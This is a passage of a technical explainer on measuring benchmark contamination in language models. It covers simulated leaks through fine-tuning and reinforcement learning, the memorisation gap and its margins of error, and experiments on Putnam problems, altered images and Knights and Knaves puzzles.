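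Mixing other data with the benchmark questions makes the simulation more realistic and should help the model keep its general abilities. Training on the benchmark alone is quicker and usually makes the model memorise it more strongly. Sun and colleagues checked whether the training had worked by measuring the rise in accuracy on the original questions and the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct. The table gives averages over their ten models.

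| Benchmark | Gain in points, mild | Gain in points, intensive | Correct answers kept, mild | Correct answers kept, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.2 | 11.2 | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| MMLU | 6.9 | 8.8 | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 18.1 | 29.6 | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K | 11.5 | 17.7 | 89.1% | 93.3% |
| RepliQA | 26.5 | 38.4 | 63.1% | 74.8% |

The averages combine very different outcomes. On RepliQA, one model gained 92.9 points from the intensive recipe, but Falcon3-10B gained only 1.9. The facts are fictional, so Falcon3-10B can't have been near the ceiling before training, and it evidently didn't memorise them during training. Its results on RepliQA variants therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the variants resist memorisation.

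Sun and colleagues conclude that the models kept more than 90% of their correct answers in most cases. That is true overall, but under the mild recipe five of the ten models fell below 90% on GSM8K, and all ten did on RepliQA. The RepliQA figures are noisy because the models had few correct answers to lose. The GSM8K losses are more serious. Vicuna-7B, for example, lost 22% of its correct answers. The measure can also miss damage, because a model that used to solve a question and now recalls its answer counts as having kept it, even if it could no longer solve a similar one.

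Their third check was perplexity on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, another instruction dataset. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Sun and colleagues describe perplexity as largely unchanged, but for Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 9.23 to 12.89 after intensive training on GSM8K and to 15.06 after RepliQA. For Falcon3-10B it fell from 7.37 to 4.38 after mild training on MMLU, perhaps because OpenOrca resembles Alpaca. Such a fall may only mean that the model has adapted to the style of the text.

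The RepliQA figures also seem to contain an error. For six of the ten models, the perplexity after intensive training matches the TruthfulQA figure to two decimal places. For the other four, perplexity rose by between 10% and 63%.

A more direct check is to keep half of the original questions out of the training. If accuracy on this half rises, the model has learned something general, such as the answer format or a method, while a fall means the training has harmed the model. General learning can raise scores substantially even when no test questions leak. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning examples with no benchmark questions, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 14.7% to 33.3%.

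Sun and colleagues trained on whole benchmarks, so they could not compare trained questions with held-out questions from the same benchmark. Splitting a benchmark in half allows this comparison but reduces the sample. Half of GSM8K is still about 660 questions, but half of a 30-question mathematics contest is 15, so each question is worth almost 7 percentage points. The split should be random, except that near-identical questions should be kept in the same half.

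### Number of questions against repetitions

In *Contamination Budget* (IJCAI 2025), Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo studied how many repetitions it takes to make a model memorise an answer. They fixed the training set at 500 examples, using 500 questions once each, 50 questions ten times each, five questions 100 times each, or one question 500 times.

They trained nine models with 1 to 14 billion weights for a single pass, using LoRA at rank 16. The tasks were solving anagrams, adding numbers of three to nine digits, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). To rate difficulty, they ran 11 models on every question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how many models failed. They then tested the trained models on the questions used in training, on the rest of the same 500-question test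 set, and on 500 separate validation questions.

More repetition generally made the models better at the trained questions. On anagrams that the original models had failed, the results were as follows.

| Repetitions | Easiest group | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 8% |
| 10 | 45% | 25% |
| 20 | 86% | 20% |
| 40 | 81% | 89% |
| 60 | 100% | 84% |

Many of the fluctuations in accuracy are probably noise. At 40 repetitions, the training set holds only about 12 questions, or two or three per group, and the model already answered some of those correctly before training. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy varies too erratically to show a clear effect of difficulty. Across the tasks, accuracy on the easiest trained questions came close to 100% at around 60 repetitions, while accuracy on the hardest took 100 repetitions to reach that level or never did.

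Accuracy on questions left out of training held steady up to about ten repetitions. Beyond that, it fell on anagrams and addition, and the validation score on anagrams dropped below that of the original models. The decline was much smaller on the multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a slight drop above 40 repetitions. A check on unrelated text or tasks could therefore miss damage to the skill that the benchmark tests.

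Heavy repetition of the original questions in training can widen the memorisation gap by making the model worse at the task. Suppose a clean model scores 50% on both the originals and the variants, and heavy repetition raises its score on the originals to 90% but lowers its score on the variants to 40%. The gap is now 50 points, but 10 of them come from this decline. Accuracy on a held-out half of the questions would probably fall too, which would reveal the damage.

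The fixed budget leaves the cause of the damage uncertain. Every version used 500 training examples in batches of eight, or about 63 updates to the weights, so more repetition meant fewer different questions. The damage may have come from too much repetition or too little variety. To separate the two, an experimenter could hold the number of different questions constant and add repetitions, or replace the missing variety with other data.

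Training on questions can also change how a model answers. After training on one multiple-choice benchmark, some models improved on the hardest MedMCQA questions, but only up to 25% accuracy, the level expected from guessing among four options. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to pick an option even when unsure.

### What "until convergence" means

Training "until convergence" can mean training until the loss stops falling, or until the model answers nearly all of the trained questions correctly. On a multiple-choice test, the model usually reaches high accuracy before its loss stops falling. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and the others 30%, 20% and 10% is already correct, but its loss on that answer is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and can still fall towards zero.

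When the model has to write out a solution, the order can be reversed. During training, the loss for each token assumes that all earlier tokens were correct. At test time the model builds on its own output, so one wrong token can lead it away from the memorised text. If it samples each token according to its probabilities, the chance of reproducing a solution exactly is

P(exact copy) = e^(−L × average loss per token)

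where L is the number of tokens. With an average loss of 0.01, which would look nearly flat on most training charts, a 20-token solution comes out exactly 82% of the time. A 200-token solution does so only 14% of the time, and a 2,000-token one practically never.

The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so it can reproduce a long solution as long as each memorised token remains the most probable. In Schaeffer and colleagues' small models trained on 316 copies of the MATH test set, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. The same change reduced overall accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in the most heavily contaminated models, and by a factor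 of about 2 in models trained on ten copies or fewer.

A larger model that fails to recall the memorised text may solve the problem another way, or it may write a different solution and get it wrong. So even extensive training on long solutions may not bring a reasoning model close to 100%. Wang and colleagues trained four reasoning models on benchmark questions with written-out reasoning, holding out half of the questions. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 60.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 59.8% to 69.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. If these scores cover both halves, perfect recall of the trained half would have raised them to about 74% and 80%, even with no improvement on the other half.

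The best stopping rule is to test the copy on the trained questions at regular intervals, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit as in the final evaluation, and to stop when accuracy levels off. The experimenter should report that accuracy along with the loss. Saving checkpoints during training also helps, because the memorisation gap and the accuracy may peak at different points.

### Leaks through reinforcement learning

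Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Test questions can also leak into this stage, but the model is then trained on its own attempts rather than on the published solutions.

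What the model can memorise depends on whether it is trained with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the training signal for an attempt is roughly its reward minus the average reward for that question. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successful ones get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight (1 − 0.99⁸). Fine-tuning can teach such a model the answer directly, but reinforcement learning can't teach it until an attempt succeeds by chance.

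*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds a similar pattern in ordinary training. The models improved mostly on problems they already found easy, and when they did learn hard ones, they tended to forget easy ones. The average reward can therefore level off even if the model hasn't learned all of its training questions.

Wang and colleagues compared the effects of leaking half of the questions from six benchmarks during fine-tuning, during a short run of GRPO, or during both. The table shows average accuracy for the most informative combinations.

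| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Leaked questions | None | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Clean | Leaked questions | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| Leaked questions | Clean | 45.6% | 41.7% |

Leaking the questions during fine-tuning added 8.8 points for Qwen and 7.4 for Llama. Leaking them during reinforcement learning changed scores by −0.8 and +2.2 points compared with clean reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues report no significant effect. A leak during fine-tuning still raised scores by 5.0 and 6.3 points after clean reinforcement learning (last row). These scores are for whole benchmarks, two of which have only 30 questions. A longer run might produce a larger effect.

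Reinforcement learning leaves traces of the questions it used. Tao and colleagues added half of several benchmarks to the training data, repeating each question two to four times, then prompted the model to solve each question in a different way from its first attempt. On trained questions, the model's second attempt tended to stay closer to its first than on untrained ones. A score based on this ranked a trained question above an untrained one 70% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, where chance is 50%. Perplexity, which can reveal leaks during fine-tuning, did so 51% of the time. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also describes reasoning paths that converge during training.

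*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) found traces of training in the models' internal activity. For trained problems, this activity varied less across paraphrases than it did for untrained ones, and changed more when the researchers blanked out key information. However, the trained problems came from the models' own training sets and the untrained ones from a 2026 mathematics contest, so some of the difference may be due to the problems themselves.

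None of these experiments compared accuracy on the leaked questions with accuracy on variants, so they do not measure the memorisation gap. There are reasons to expect a smaller gap than after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts the model can already produce, and more reliable reasoning should help with the variants too. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), researchers used both methods to train all the weights of the same base models on the same data. The models trained by reinforcement learning improved across a wide range of tasks, while the fine-tuned ones sometimes lost general ability. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* points out that earlier comparisons favouring reinforcement learning often used short fine-tuning runs or training data without long reasoning. A small gap after a leak through reinforcement learning is plausible but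 unproven, so an experimenter who suspects this kind of leak in a released model should simulate it directly.

Reinforcement learning can also reveal that the starting model was already contaminated. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with rewards that did not depend on correct answers. This training brought out memorised answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, but improved accuracy on the newer LiveMathBench only marginally. The model must have had the MATH-500 answers already, since the rewards gave no information about them. A simpler way to check the starting model is to run a text-completion test like the one He and colleagues used.

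### Common failures

The table lists four ways in which the training can go wrong, with the symptoms to look for and the effect on the result.

| Failure | Symptoms | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Under test conditions, accuracy on the trained originals is little higher than the clean model's, or no higher than on the held-out half. | The added gap is close to zero, and the variants seem to resist memorisation when there was little to resist. |
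| Damaged general ability | Accuracy on the held-out half and the variants falls below the clean model's. Perplexity on ordinary text may rise. | The gap can widen without any further memorisation. |
| Changed answer format | The grader rejects correct answers because a marker is missing or the text is cut off. Or accuracy rises on every set because the model has learned the expected format. | Scores move for reasons unrelated to memory, and the gap changes if the originals and variants are affected differently. |
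| Starting model already contaminated | Before training, the model completes questions from fragments or has a large baseline gap on variants of equal difficulty. Training with random rewards raises its score on the originals. | The added gap understates what a leak can do, because part of the leak is in the baseline. |

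## Computing the gap, with the Putnam experiment as the example

Every gap in this kind of experiment comes from four scores, two for the clean model and two for the contaminated copy.

### Four scores and three gaps

Let O₀ and V₀ be the clean model's accuracy on the originals and the variants, and O₁ and V₁ the contaminated copy's. Then:

baseline gap = O₀ − V₀

gap after training = O₁ − V₁

added gap = (O₁ − V₁) − (O₀ − V₀)

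The added gap also equals (O₁ − O₀) − (V₁ − V₀), the rise on the originals minus the rise on the variants. Statisticians call this a difference in differences.

Gulati and colleagues ran the experiment with 100 of their Putnam variations and the corresponding original problems. They trained a model with LoRA to predict the next token until it converged, and scored it before and after training.

| | Originals | Variants | Gap |
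|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 12% | 11 points |
| After training | 80% | 33% | 47 points |
| Change | +57 points | +21 points | +36 points |

The gap was 11 points before training and 47 after, so training added 36. Accuracy on the variants also rose by 21 points. Gulati and colleagues call this increase modest, although it nearly tripled the score.

### What each formula assumes

The gap after training measures memorisation only if a model with no memory of the originals would do equally well on both sets. The baseline gap of 11 points casts doubt on that assumption.

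We can't tell from the four scores whether the variants are harder or the starting model had already memorised some of the originals. Putnam problems and their solutions have been public for decades, and Gulati and colleagues interpret such gaps in released models as signs of contamination. If they are right, their starting model was probably contaminated too.

The benchmark adds a small final step to 221 of its 522 problems so that the answer is a single expression. This makes some published answers less useful to a model that has seen them. For example, a 2016 problem asks which positive integers *n* have a certain property, and the answer is 1 and every number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. The benchmark's version asks for the sum of the first *k* such numbers, which is 2*k*² − 4*k* + 3. A model that remembers the published answer still has to work out the sum, unless it was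 trained on the benchmark's own solutions.

The added gap excludes any difference that existed at the start. Using it to measure memorisation means assuming that, without memorisation, this difference would have stayed the same in percentage points as the model improved. Under this assumption, a copy that scores 33% on the variants would have scored 33 + 11 = 44% on the originals without memorising them, and memorisation accounts for the other 36 points.

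Other assumptions are just as reasonable, but they give very different results. Before training, the model solved about 1.9 times as many originals as variants (23 ÷ 12). If that ratio had stayed the same, the copy would have scored about 63% on the originals without memorising them. Another option is to keep the ratio of the odds constant, where the odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones.

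| What would have stayed the same | Expected score on originals without memorisation | Points due to memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 44% | 36 |
| Ratio of the odds | 52% | 28 |
| Ratio of the scores | 63% | 17 |

The ratios are unreliable because they rest on only 23 and 12 correct answers, but the table still shows that "36 points added by memorisation" depends on both the data and an assumption. The choice of assumption matters less when the baseline gap is close to zero, which is another reason to make the variants as hard as the originals. Holding half of the originals out of training would help more, because a measurement would then replace the assumption.

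The size of the added gap also depends on how many questions the model can solve without memory, because recalling an answer adds nothing to the score if the model would have found it anyway. Suppose the copy can solve a share *s* of the originals and recalls a share *r* of the rest. If memory does not help with the variants, then:

added gap = *r* × (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 44%, an added gap of 36 points means the copy recalled about 64% of the originals it could not solve. A stronger model that solved 90% of the problems and recalled the same share of the rest would have an added gap of only about 6 points. This makes added gaps hard to compare between models of different ability.

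### Margins of error

With only 100 problems, chance has a large effect on each score. If a model has accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error of that accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For independent scores, the squared standard errors add up, and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times the square root of the total. For the gap after training, this gives:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.12

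So the gap is 47 ± 12 points. The added gap is 36 ± 16 points, with a wider margin because it combines four uncertain scores. Both are clearly above zero, but the added gap could be anywhere from 20 to 52 points. The baseline gap, at 11 ± 10 points, is only just distinguishable from zero.

These margins are probably too wide, because the scores are not independent. Each variant comes from an original, and a problem that is hard in one form tends to be hard in the other. If the sample contains many hard problems, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. Comparing each original with its own variant accounts for this dependence.

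For a single gap, the evaluator counts two kinds of problem. Let *b* be the number where the model gets the original right and the variant wrong, and *c* the number where it does the reverse. Then:

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Suppose the Putnam copy got the original right and the variant wrong on 49 questions, and the reverse on 2, which would fit the published totals. The gap is still 47 points, and the standard error is √(51 − 22.09) ÷ 100, or about 5.4 points, so the margin is 10.5 points instead of 12.

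For the added gap, the evaluator gives each problem a score:

*d* = (original after − variant after) − (original before − variant before)

Each term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so *d* ranges from −2 to 2. The added gap is the average of *d* over all *n* problems, and its standard error is the standard deviation of *d* divided by √*n*. Gulati and colleagues report only totals, so the paired margins are unknown, but the totals set a lower limit on them.

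| Quantity | Estimate | Margin if the scores were independent | Smallest possible paired margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline gap | 11 | ±10 | ±6 |
| Gap after training | 47 | ±12 | ±10 |
| Added gap | 36 | ±16 | ±9 |

Pairing could narrow the margin on the added gap the most, perhaps by more than a third. It would widen the margins only if the model were more likely to fail a variant when it got the original right.

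*Putnam AXIOM Dataset (ICML 2025 Version)* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) provides 500 variations of the 100 problems and has a field for the original problem behind each one, so anyone who repeats the experiment can easily pair them. Each original has several variations, so the evaluator should average their results before subtracting. Treating the variations as 500 independent questions would make the margin of error far too small, because variations of one problem share most of its difficulty.

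A bootstrap gives the interval without the formulas. The evaluator draws 100 problems at random from the 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the results for each problem together, and computes the added gap for this sample. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the computed gaps is the interval.

Repeating the test doesn't replace any of this, because repeat trials don't capture the uncertainty from having only these 100 problems. When Gulati and colleagues scored released models, they ran five trials with different variations of the same 100 problems. The spread among such trials shows how much the score depends on the particular numbers and names, and on randomness in the model's answers.

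An interval based on the problems also doesn't cover differences between training runs. Another copy of the model, trained on the same data in a different order, might memorise more or less. An experimenter has to train several copies to measure this variation.

### Variants that keep the original answer

The Putnam set allows one more calculation, because 63 of its 100 variations keep the answer of the original.

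After training, the copy got 20 of the 100 originals wrong. Even if all 20 were among the 63 problems whose variants have the same answer as the original, the copy got at least 43 of those originals right. It got only 33 variants right in the whole set, so it got at most 33 right in this group. For at least 10 problems, then, the copy got the original right and the variant wrong, even though both had the same answer. This assumes that the test used each of the 100 problems once.

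The true number is probably higher than the minimum of ten. If the right answers were spread evenly across both groups, the copy would have solved about 50 of the 63 originals and 21 of their variants, which leaves about 30 such problems. That estimate may be too high, because the variants that keep their answers are probably easier for a copy that has memorised the originals.

In these cases, the copy's success on the original depended on the names or the wording. If it had linked each answer to the mathematical content, it would have repeated the answer when the question was reworded. Part of the 47-point gap therefore comes from memory that failed to transfer to a reworded question, and that part is little evidence of whether the copy could solve the problem with new numbers.

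The copy may instead have solved some of the ten originals by reasoning, then made a slip on the variant. The same could have happened before training, when the model got at least 11 originals right but their variants wrong.

The grading could also be responsible. Some Putnam answers contain a variable, such as a 2022 problem whose answer is *n*. If a variation renames *n* as *p*, the right answer presumably becomes *p*. The grader converts the model's answer and the reference answer into algebraic expressions, subtracts one from the other and accepts the model's answer only if the result is zero. A copy that recalled *n* would be marked wrong, because *n* − *p* isn't zero. An evaluator can check for this by looking for the original answer among the responses marked wrong.

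Guessing affects the gap too. In an appendix that seems to describe an earlier version of the benchmark, eight of 60 variations have only two possible answers. A copy that has fully memorised the original of such a question but can only guess at the variant will get the variant right half the time, so its expected gap on that question is 50 points instead of 100.

### What the paper leaves out

Gulati and colleagues' one-paragraph description of the experiment doesn't name the model. The starting scores of 23% and 12% match only one of the 21 models in their results table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. This is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. The table lists a version with 32 billion weights separately, so the matching row probably refers to a smaller one.

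Which model was trained affects how to interpret the result. A model of this kind normally writes long chains of reasoning, but official competition solutions are short, so training on them could change how it approaches every problem, including the variants.

The paragraph also omits the rank of the LoRA add-on, the learning rate, the number of passes and the test for convergence. It doesn't specify whether the copy was trained on the 100 originals behind the variations or on all 522 problems. With 522, the copy would have had over five times as many worked solutions to learn general methods from. Anyone repeating the experiment could look for these details in the code repository linked in the paper.

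The paper reports no scores for a held-out half. The benchmark's 422 problems without variations could have served as a held-out set if the copy did not train on them. They would not perfectly match the 100 problems with variations, which Gulati and colleagues chose partly for how easily they could be varied, but they would have given some idea of how much the copy's general ability had changed.

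The experiment used one model and one training recipe, so it doesn't show how the gap depends on the dose or on the model's ability.

### The same comparison with altered images

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, vision-language models that answer questions about images, on multiple-choice benchmarks for one, two or three passes. They then scored the clean models and the contaminated copies on the same altered images.

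Their variants keep the question and its options but change the image so that another option becomes correct. In one example, a speed limit sign reads 35 in the original image and 45 in the altered one. The researchers picked a new answer at random and had GPT-4o write a detailed description of an image that would fit it. An image generator then drew the new image, following the outlines of the original to preserve the layout. People removed every image without one clear answer, which left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes.

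The table shows results on those 440 questions. "All weights" means full fine-tuning, including the part of the model that processes images.

| Model | Training | Originals | Variants | Gap | Added gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 52.0% | 56.4% | −4.3 | |
| LLaVA | LoRA, 1 pass | 62.7% | 51.4% | 11.4 | 15.7 |
| LLaVA | LoRA, 3 passes | 79.5% | 44.8% | 34.8 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA | All weights, 3 passes | 70.2% | 52.0% | 18.2 | 22.5 |
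| Qwen2-VL | None | 70.5% | 71.4% | −0.9 | |
| Qwen2-VL | LoRA, 3 passes | 88.9% | 61.6% | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | All weights, 1 pass | 74.8% | 39.1% | 35.7 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | All weights, 3 passes | 87.5% | 40.5% | 47.0 | 48.0 |

Both clean models scored slightly higher on the variants, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The baseline gap is therefore close to zero, so the choice between points and ratios matters much less than in the Putnam experiment. The larger sample also reduces the margin of error. Even if the scores are treated as independent, the largest added gap is 48 points with a margin of about 8, half the margin for Putnam.

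The training method that produces the larger gap varies by model. After three passes, LoRA's added gap was 17 points larger than full fine-tuning's for LLaVA, but 20 points smaller for Qwen2-VL. Park and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to make sure scores on the originals rose. That is sensible for testing a detector, but it means the gaps are not estimates of what an accidental leak would typically produce.

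Mixing RealWorldQA with other benchmarks barely reduced the gap. When RealWorldQA made up only 6.7% of a mixture of six benchmarks, LLaVA still had a gap of 33.4 points after three passes with LoRA, compared with 34.8 when it trained on RealWorldQA alone. Training on reworded questions with the original images reduced the gap to 20.2 points. This leak was still detectable because the altered images change the answer.

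Park and colleagues also tried real photographs as variants, using NaturalBench, which has pairs of photographs for which the same question has different answers. They trained LLaVA on one photograph from each pair and tested it on both. The clean model scored about 66% on each set. After three passes with all weights trained, the trained copy scored 98.6% on the photographs it had seen and 52.7% on the others, so the large gaps on RealWorldQA are unlikely to come from artificial images alone.

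### Judging a model without its baseline

Park and colleagues propose a detector that needs no clean model. It flags a model as contaminated if the model does worse on the variants than on the originals. This assumes that the baseline gap is zero or negative. The detector would flag the Putnam starting model, which has a gap of 11 points, even before any training on the benchmark.

Variants that are easier than the originals cause the opposite error. On MMStar, a second image benchmark, clean LLaVA scored 37.8% on the originals and 69.3% on the variants, a baseline gap of −31.5 points. Park and colleagues observe that the altered images often show the important details more clearly. After one pass with LoRA, the copy scored 52.5% on the originals and 44.2% on the variants. Its gap was 8.3 points, but the added gap was 39.8 points. A weaker leak that added 25 points would have left the gap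 negative, and the detector would have classified the model as clean.

The detector also does not account for the margin of error. To imitate a leak in earlier training, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 general training examples and trained LLaVA on the mixture for one pass. The copy scored 51.8% on the originals and 50.0% on the variants, so the detector flagged it, although accuracy on the originals had not risen. The added gap was 6.1 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, again treating the scores as independent, so chance could explain it.

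Filtering can change the result more than sampling error does. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 model choosing which altered images to keep. o3 kept 294 images, 253 of which were among the 440 that people had approved. For Qwen2-VL trained with LoRA for three passes, the gap was 27.3 points on the human selection and 5.4 points on o3's. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference, so an evaluator who uses automatic filtering should check the gap on a sample that people have approved.

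### When accuracy on the variants falls

Training raised accuracy on both the originals and the variants in the Putnam experiment, but in the image experiment it raised accuracy on the originals and lowered it on the variants. Training all of Qwen2-VL's weights for three passes there raised accuracy by 17 points on the originals and lowered it by 31 on the variants, so the drop on the variants accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase in the gap.

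Memorisation alone can cause such a fall. The altered image comes with the same question and options as the original, but the old answer is now wrong. A copy that recalls the old answer will fail the variant even if the clean model could have read the correct answer from the image. General damage to the model would also lower the score.

A rough calculation can help to tell them apart. Suppose the copy answers a share *m* of the questions from memory, regardless of whether it could have solved them. Memory is always right on the originals and always wrong on the variants, so:

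O₁ = O₀ + *m* × (1 − O₀)

V₁ = V₀ × (1 − *m*)

After one pass with all weights trained, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the variants fell from 71.4% to 39.1%, which gives an *m* of 45%. With that *m*, accuracy on the originals should have risen to about 84%, but it reached only 74.8%. Under these assumptions, memory alone does not explain both scores, which suggests that the training also made the model worse at the task. After three passes, the same calculation gives an expected 83% on the originals, and the copy scored 87.5%, which shows less sign of damage.

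The copy's wrong answers offer a more direct check. Memory is the likely cause if the copy mostly chooses the option that was correct for the original image, while damage is more likely if its errors are spread over all the wrong options. Scores on held-out images would also help, but Park and colleagues trained on whole benchmarks, so they had none.

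## What the model learns besides the memorised answers

In the Putnam experiment, the copy trained only on the original questions, but its accuracy on the variants also rose by 21 points. Part of that rise may be recall, since most of the variants keep the original answer. But the copy may also have become better at this kind of problem, because training on questions with their solutions is a form of practice.

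A copy trained on the baker question and a thousand others like it can learn more than the answer 73. It can learn the answer format, such as ending with the marker the grader looks for, and facts and vocabulary that many of the questions share. It can also learn the method, which here is to multiply before subtracting. All of this helps it answer the 17-tray variant and questions it has never seen in any form.

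The memorisation gap mostly leaves out what the model learns besides the memorised answers, because that learning raises accuracy on both the original questions and their variants. A leak can therefore inflate a score by much more than the gap. The gap also measures recall imperfectly. It shrinks if the model can still recall an answer after the question is reworded, and it grows if the model relies on a shaky method that fails when a detail changes.

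### Puzzles with an unlimited supply of variants

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied recall and learning together in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each character in these puzzles is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Each character makes a statement, and the task is to work out which characters are knights and which are knaves.

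In one two-person puzzle, Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so Oliver must be the opposite of Jacob, which again makes him a knight. Oliver's own statement must therefore be true, and we can use it to work out whether Jacob is a knight or a knave.

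| Version | Oliver's statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave | Oliver is a knight, Jacob a knave |
| One detail changed | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight | Both are knights |
| Whole statement replaced | If Oliver is a knight, then Jacob is a knight | Both are knights |

A program writes the puzzles and solves them by trying every combination of knights and knaves. It keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution. For the two logical changes in the table, it also requires the new answer to differ from the old one, so a memorised answer is always wrong. Other variants change only the wording, such as by using unusual names, reordering the statements or replacing "knight" and "knave" with "saint" and "sinner". The grader accepts an answer only if it identifies everyone correctly, so a random guess on an eight-person puzzle has a 1 in 256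 chance of being right.

### The LiMem score

Xie and colleagues measure memorisation with a score called LiMem, short for "local inconsistency-based memorisation":

LiMem = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved consistently) ÷ all puzzles

A model solves a puzzle consistently if it gets both the original and the variant right. Suppose a copy solves nine of ten originals and the variants of five of those nine. Its LiMem is (9 − 5) ÷ 10, or 40%.

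The same copy's memorisation gap may be smaller than its LiMem. If the copy also solves the variant of the one original it failed, it has six variants right, and the gap is 90% − 60% = 30 points. LiMem is the share of questions where the model gets only the original right. The gap subtracts from this the share where it gets only the variant right. LiMem can therefore never be negative, and inconsistent answers raise it even without memorisation. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would have a gap of about zero but a LiMem of 16% (0.8 × 0.2).

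For this reason, LiMem on the training puzzles needs to be compared with LiMem on puzzles the copy has never seen. Xie and colleagues had such puzzles because their program produced a separate test set.

### Memorising and improving at once

They trained two models from 2024, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, separately on each puzzle size. There were 1,000 training puzzles for each size from three to eight people, but only 200 for two people because so few different puzzles of that size exist. They trained Llama3-8B using LoRA at rank 32, typically for 50 passes over the data, by which point it had stopped improving. They trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for only five passes because of their budget. One version of the training text contained only the puzzle and the answer, while another also included reasoning steps written by the program.

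The copies memorised many of the puzzles. Accuracy on the training puzzles was high for three and five people, and GPT-4o-mini came close to 100%. LiMem, the share of puzzles where a copy solved the original but failed the variant, was around 50% on eight-person training puzzles. It was higher for larger puzzles and generally lower for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama3-8B.

Logical changes produced higher scores than wording changes. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the models can understand the same puzzle when it is phrased differently. But recall could have the same effect, because the wording variants keep the original solution. A copy that has linked a puzzle's content to the pattern "first person knight, second person knave" can reuse that pattern after the names change.

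Defining knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers produced a far higher LiMem score than the other changes of wording. The copies got almost everything wrong, and Llama3-8B's score reached about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. If so, the score here mostly reflects an association learned in earlier training rather than memory of particular puzzles.

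Comparing test puzzles with training puzzles also helps show how much of the LiMem score comes from memorisation. Among the five- and eight-person puzzles the model had solved, it still solved the changed versions more often for test puzzles than for training puzzles, which is what memorising the training answers would produce. The two rates were similar for three-person puzzles, so much of the three-person score may come from fragile solving unrelated to having seen the puzzles.

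While the copies memorised, their accuracy on unseen puzzles rose too. The share of solved training puzzles that failed after a change went down during training, even as LiMem went up. Those two trends are compatible, as an invented example shows:

| | Solved | Solved consistently | Solved puzzles that fail after a change | LiMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training, of 100 puzzles | 20 | 4 | 80% | 16% |
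| Late in training, of 100 puzzles | 90 | 45 | 50% | 45% |

LiMem nearly triples, but the copy also solves 41 more puzzles, and still solves them after they are changed. An evaluator who looked only at LiMem would miss this improvement.

Training on puzzles of one size generally improved performance on other sizes. In the most striking test, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, giving it the answers but no reasoning steps. The trained model solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of unseen puzzles with four or five people. There are around 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles of this type, so the model can have seen only a negligible share of them in training. It must have learned something that applies to new puzzles.

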